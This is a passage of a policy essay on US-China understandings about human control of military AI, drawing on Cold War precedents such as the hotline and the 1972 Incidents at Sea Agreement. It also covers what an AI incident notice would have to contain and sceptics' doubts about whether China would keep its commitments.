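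"Involved" is even looser. In the weakest sense, people are involved in almost every war because they decide to start it. A stronger sense would require a person to review each target with enough time to reject it. The United States probably did not mean that, since it had already helped remove such a requirement from the UN's draft framework on autonomous weapons.

A recommended target list would not breach any of the three versions, because an officer still approves the strike. The Pentagon could therefore have run its Iran campaign just as it did under any of them, and China, which has similar plans, has little reason to ask for stricter terms.

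*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much weaker in form, since both governments put the earlier statement in writing.

### Confidence-building measures in the Cold War

The channel for incidents is easier to assess because states have long experience with such arrangements. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) defines confidence-building measures as actions by one or more states that build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict. These measures usually involve openness, notification or monitoring.

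The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long letter offering a way to end the crisis. It took about 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages gave translators time to be accurate. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to investigate. The message imposed no limits, but it explained flights that Soviet forces nearby might have misread.

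The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other but did not limit either fleet. The two navies had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The navies also exchanged information about collisions and met every year to review complaints. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused.

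The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But rules for avoiding accidents are little use when one side wants contact. In 1988, despite the agreement, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

### What carries over to AI

Lonergan argues that the September arrangements belong to this tradition rather than to arms control. They would not change the balance of AI power and include no means of verification or enforcement. The purpose carries over from the Cold War, because two rivals that both fear an accidental war can explain themselves to each other even if they trust each other on little else. Both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions, although China also sees AI as a possible threat to the ruling party. In a trust dilemma, where each side would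 restrain itself if it expected the other to, better information could make restraint more likely.

Lonergan also sees new difficulties in both the rivalry and the technology. One is that a commander today may not know whether a person or a program is steering the boat ahead, whereas two captains in 1972 could see each other's ships. CNAS reported in 2021 that drones had already been involved in escalating incidents in the East and South China Seas. It argued that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine would follow its programming even when the rules no longer made sense. The best models of late 2026 can interpret an order like that, but a small patrol boat may run something far simpler, and the other side can't tell which kind of system it is facing.

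The rules of conduct that Lamberth and Scharre suggest for crewless warships could still follow the 1972 model. For example, the rules could forbid approaching another ship at high speed, which radar can record.

### What an incident notice would have to contain

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation abroad, and then to supply details such as the probable cause. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

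A notice about a military AI incident would need similar information, and each part gives the sender a reason to keep quiet.

| Part of the notice | Why the recipient needs it | Why the sender might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and system involved | To match the notice with its own radar records | It may reveal a secret deployment |
| What the system did, and whether anyone ordered it | To tell an error from an attack | It admits fault |
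| Probable cause | To judge whether it could happen again | It shows a rival how to cause the failure on purpose |
| Whether the system has stopped, and what the sender has done about it | To decide whether to hold fire | Grounding similar systems leaves a gap in the sender's defences |

A useful first notice would be short, perhaps giving only the time, the place and a statement that nobody ordered the action, because the recipient may have to decide within minutes how to respond. The explanation would follow, since the sender may not know the cause for weeks.

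The recipient also has to decide whether to believe a notice of an accident. A notice is most convincing when it comes with a step that a liar would have strong reason to avoid. Suppose Chinese officers think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. An attacker would also claim an accident, so the claim alone leaves the probability of an accident at 50 percent. Now suppose that nine in ten governments that had suffered a real accident would ground all drones of the same type, but only one in ten attackers would. If the officers see that the drones have landed, the probability of an accident rises to 90 percent.

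Radiation from Chernobyl crossed borders and forced the Soviet Union to admit the accident. Many AI failures would leave no trace abroad, so the government expected to report one could say nothing. Governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December might qualify. Warning Beijing early would have helped protect Chinese networks, but it might also have deprived American intelligence agencies of a way into them.

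### Proposals from outside government

Scholars can discuss limits that officials avoid, though they cannot commit their governments. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. An agreement on acceptable uses would apply before anything had gone wrong, unlike the incident channel, and could cover systems that work properly as well as faulty ones. It would also raise again the problem of checking how armed forces use software.

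Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed a more demanding step in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing that summer. He hoped the United States and China would take up a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). A moratorium would limit capabilities, so it would need verification, which the September arrangements do not include.

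### Whether China would keep its promises

Semafor found in May that American opinion on talking to China about AI does not divide neatly by party. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former State Department official, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. Others thought a dialogue could backfire.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the strongest version of the sceptics' case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it expects to gain in two ways. First, American courts and agencies would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They think verification could hardly prevent this. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They want the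 United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people for as long as it can, which they put at five to ten years.

The incentive they describe is real, since a country that is behind gains from a pause that binds only the leader. Their evidence that China would cheat is more mixed. They cite Chinese buyers who sought restricted American chips through cloud services, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an Anthropic product to spy on about 30 targets in 2025. But China never promised to respect American export controls, and most large powers spy, so these cases show what China will do for an advantage but not whether it keeps its commitments.

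A better test is the September 2015 promise by Xi and President Barack Obama not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. This record gives Dodge and Hochberg some support, and it is a reason to doubt any promise that outsiders cannot check.

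Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples fit their argument less well. Germany broke the limits in the Treaty of Versailles, but they acknowledge that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better verification would not have helped. They also call the Soviet record on arms control extremely poor, but the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched.

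None of this is a strong argument against an incident channel, because Dodge and Hochberg are arguing against arms control. A channel does not limit capabilities, so China cannot gain a lead by violating the agreement. If Beijing fails to report an accident, Washington is no worse off than it would be without the channel. The remaining risks are smaller. China could send a false notice to delay an American response, or learn about weaknesses in American systems from honest American notices. Dodge and Hochberg also warn that the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries build weapons. An AI dialogue could spread useful knowledge in the same way if it moved from warnings to technical advice.

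### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and warned of strategic miscalculation. American officials have since said they want to stay ahead. In The Daily Signal's May 2026 interview *Hegseth*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted guardrails but also wanted to "maintain an advantage". In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington wants rules that preserve that lead. The same complaint applies to China, whose latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

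The United States has sent unclear signals on chip controls. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington appeared to play down the controls at the May summit and leave open the possibility of changing them. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

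Chinese officials also have a specific objection to rules for avoiding military accidents. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, asked why close encounters between ships and aircraft always happened near China. He thought the best way to prevent them was for foreign forces to stay away. On this view, such rules make American patrols off the Chinese coast safer and so help them continue.

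This may explain why China has sometimes left existing channels unused. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from its American counterpart, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Soviet leaders treated the hotline as something to use when relations were worst, whereas China has withheld contact to show displeasure. Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen, Xi again warned the United States to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan. An AI incident near Taiwan would be among the most dangerous, and it could happen when Beijing was least willing to take a call.

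Some Chinese strategists still want a deal. According to Yang, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, said at the Tsinghua lecture that China and the United States should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Publishing a single sentence on military decisions, in English and Chinese, would not require either country to give up a weapon, and it would show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's account of what the two leaders agreed.
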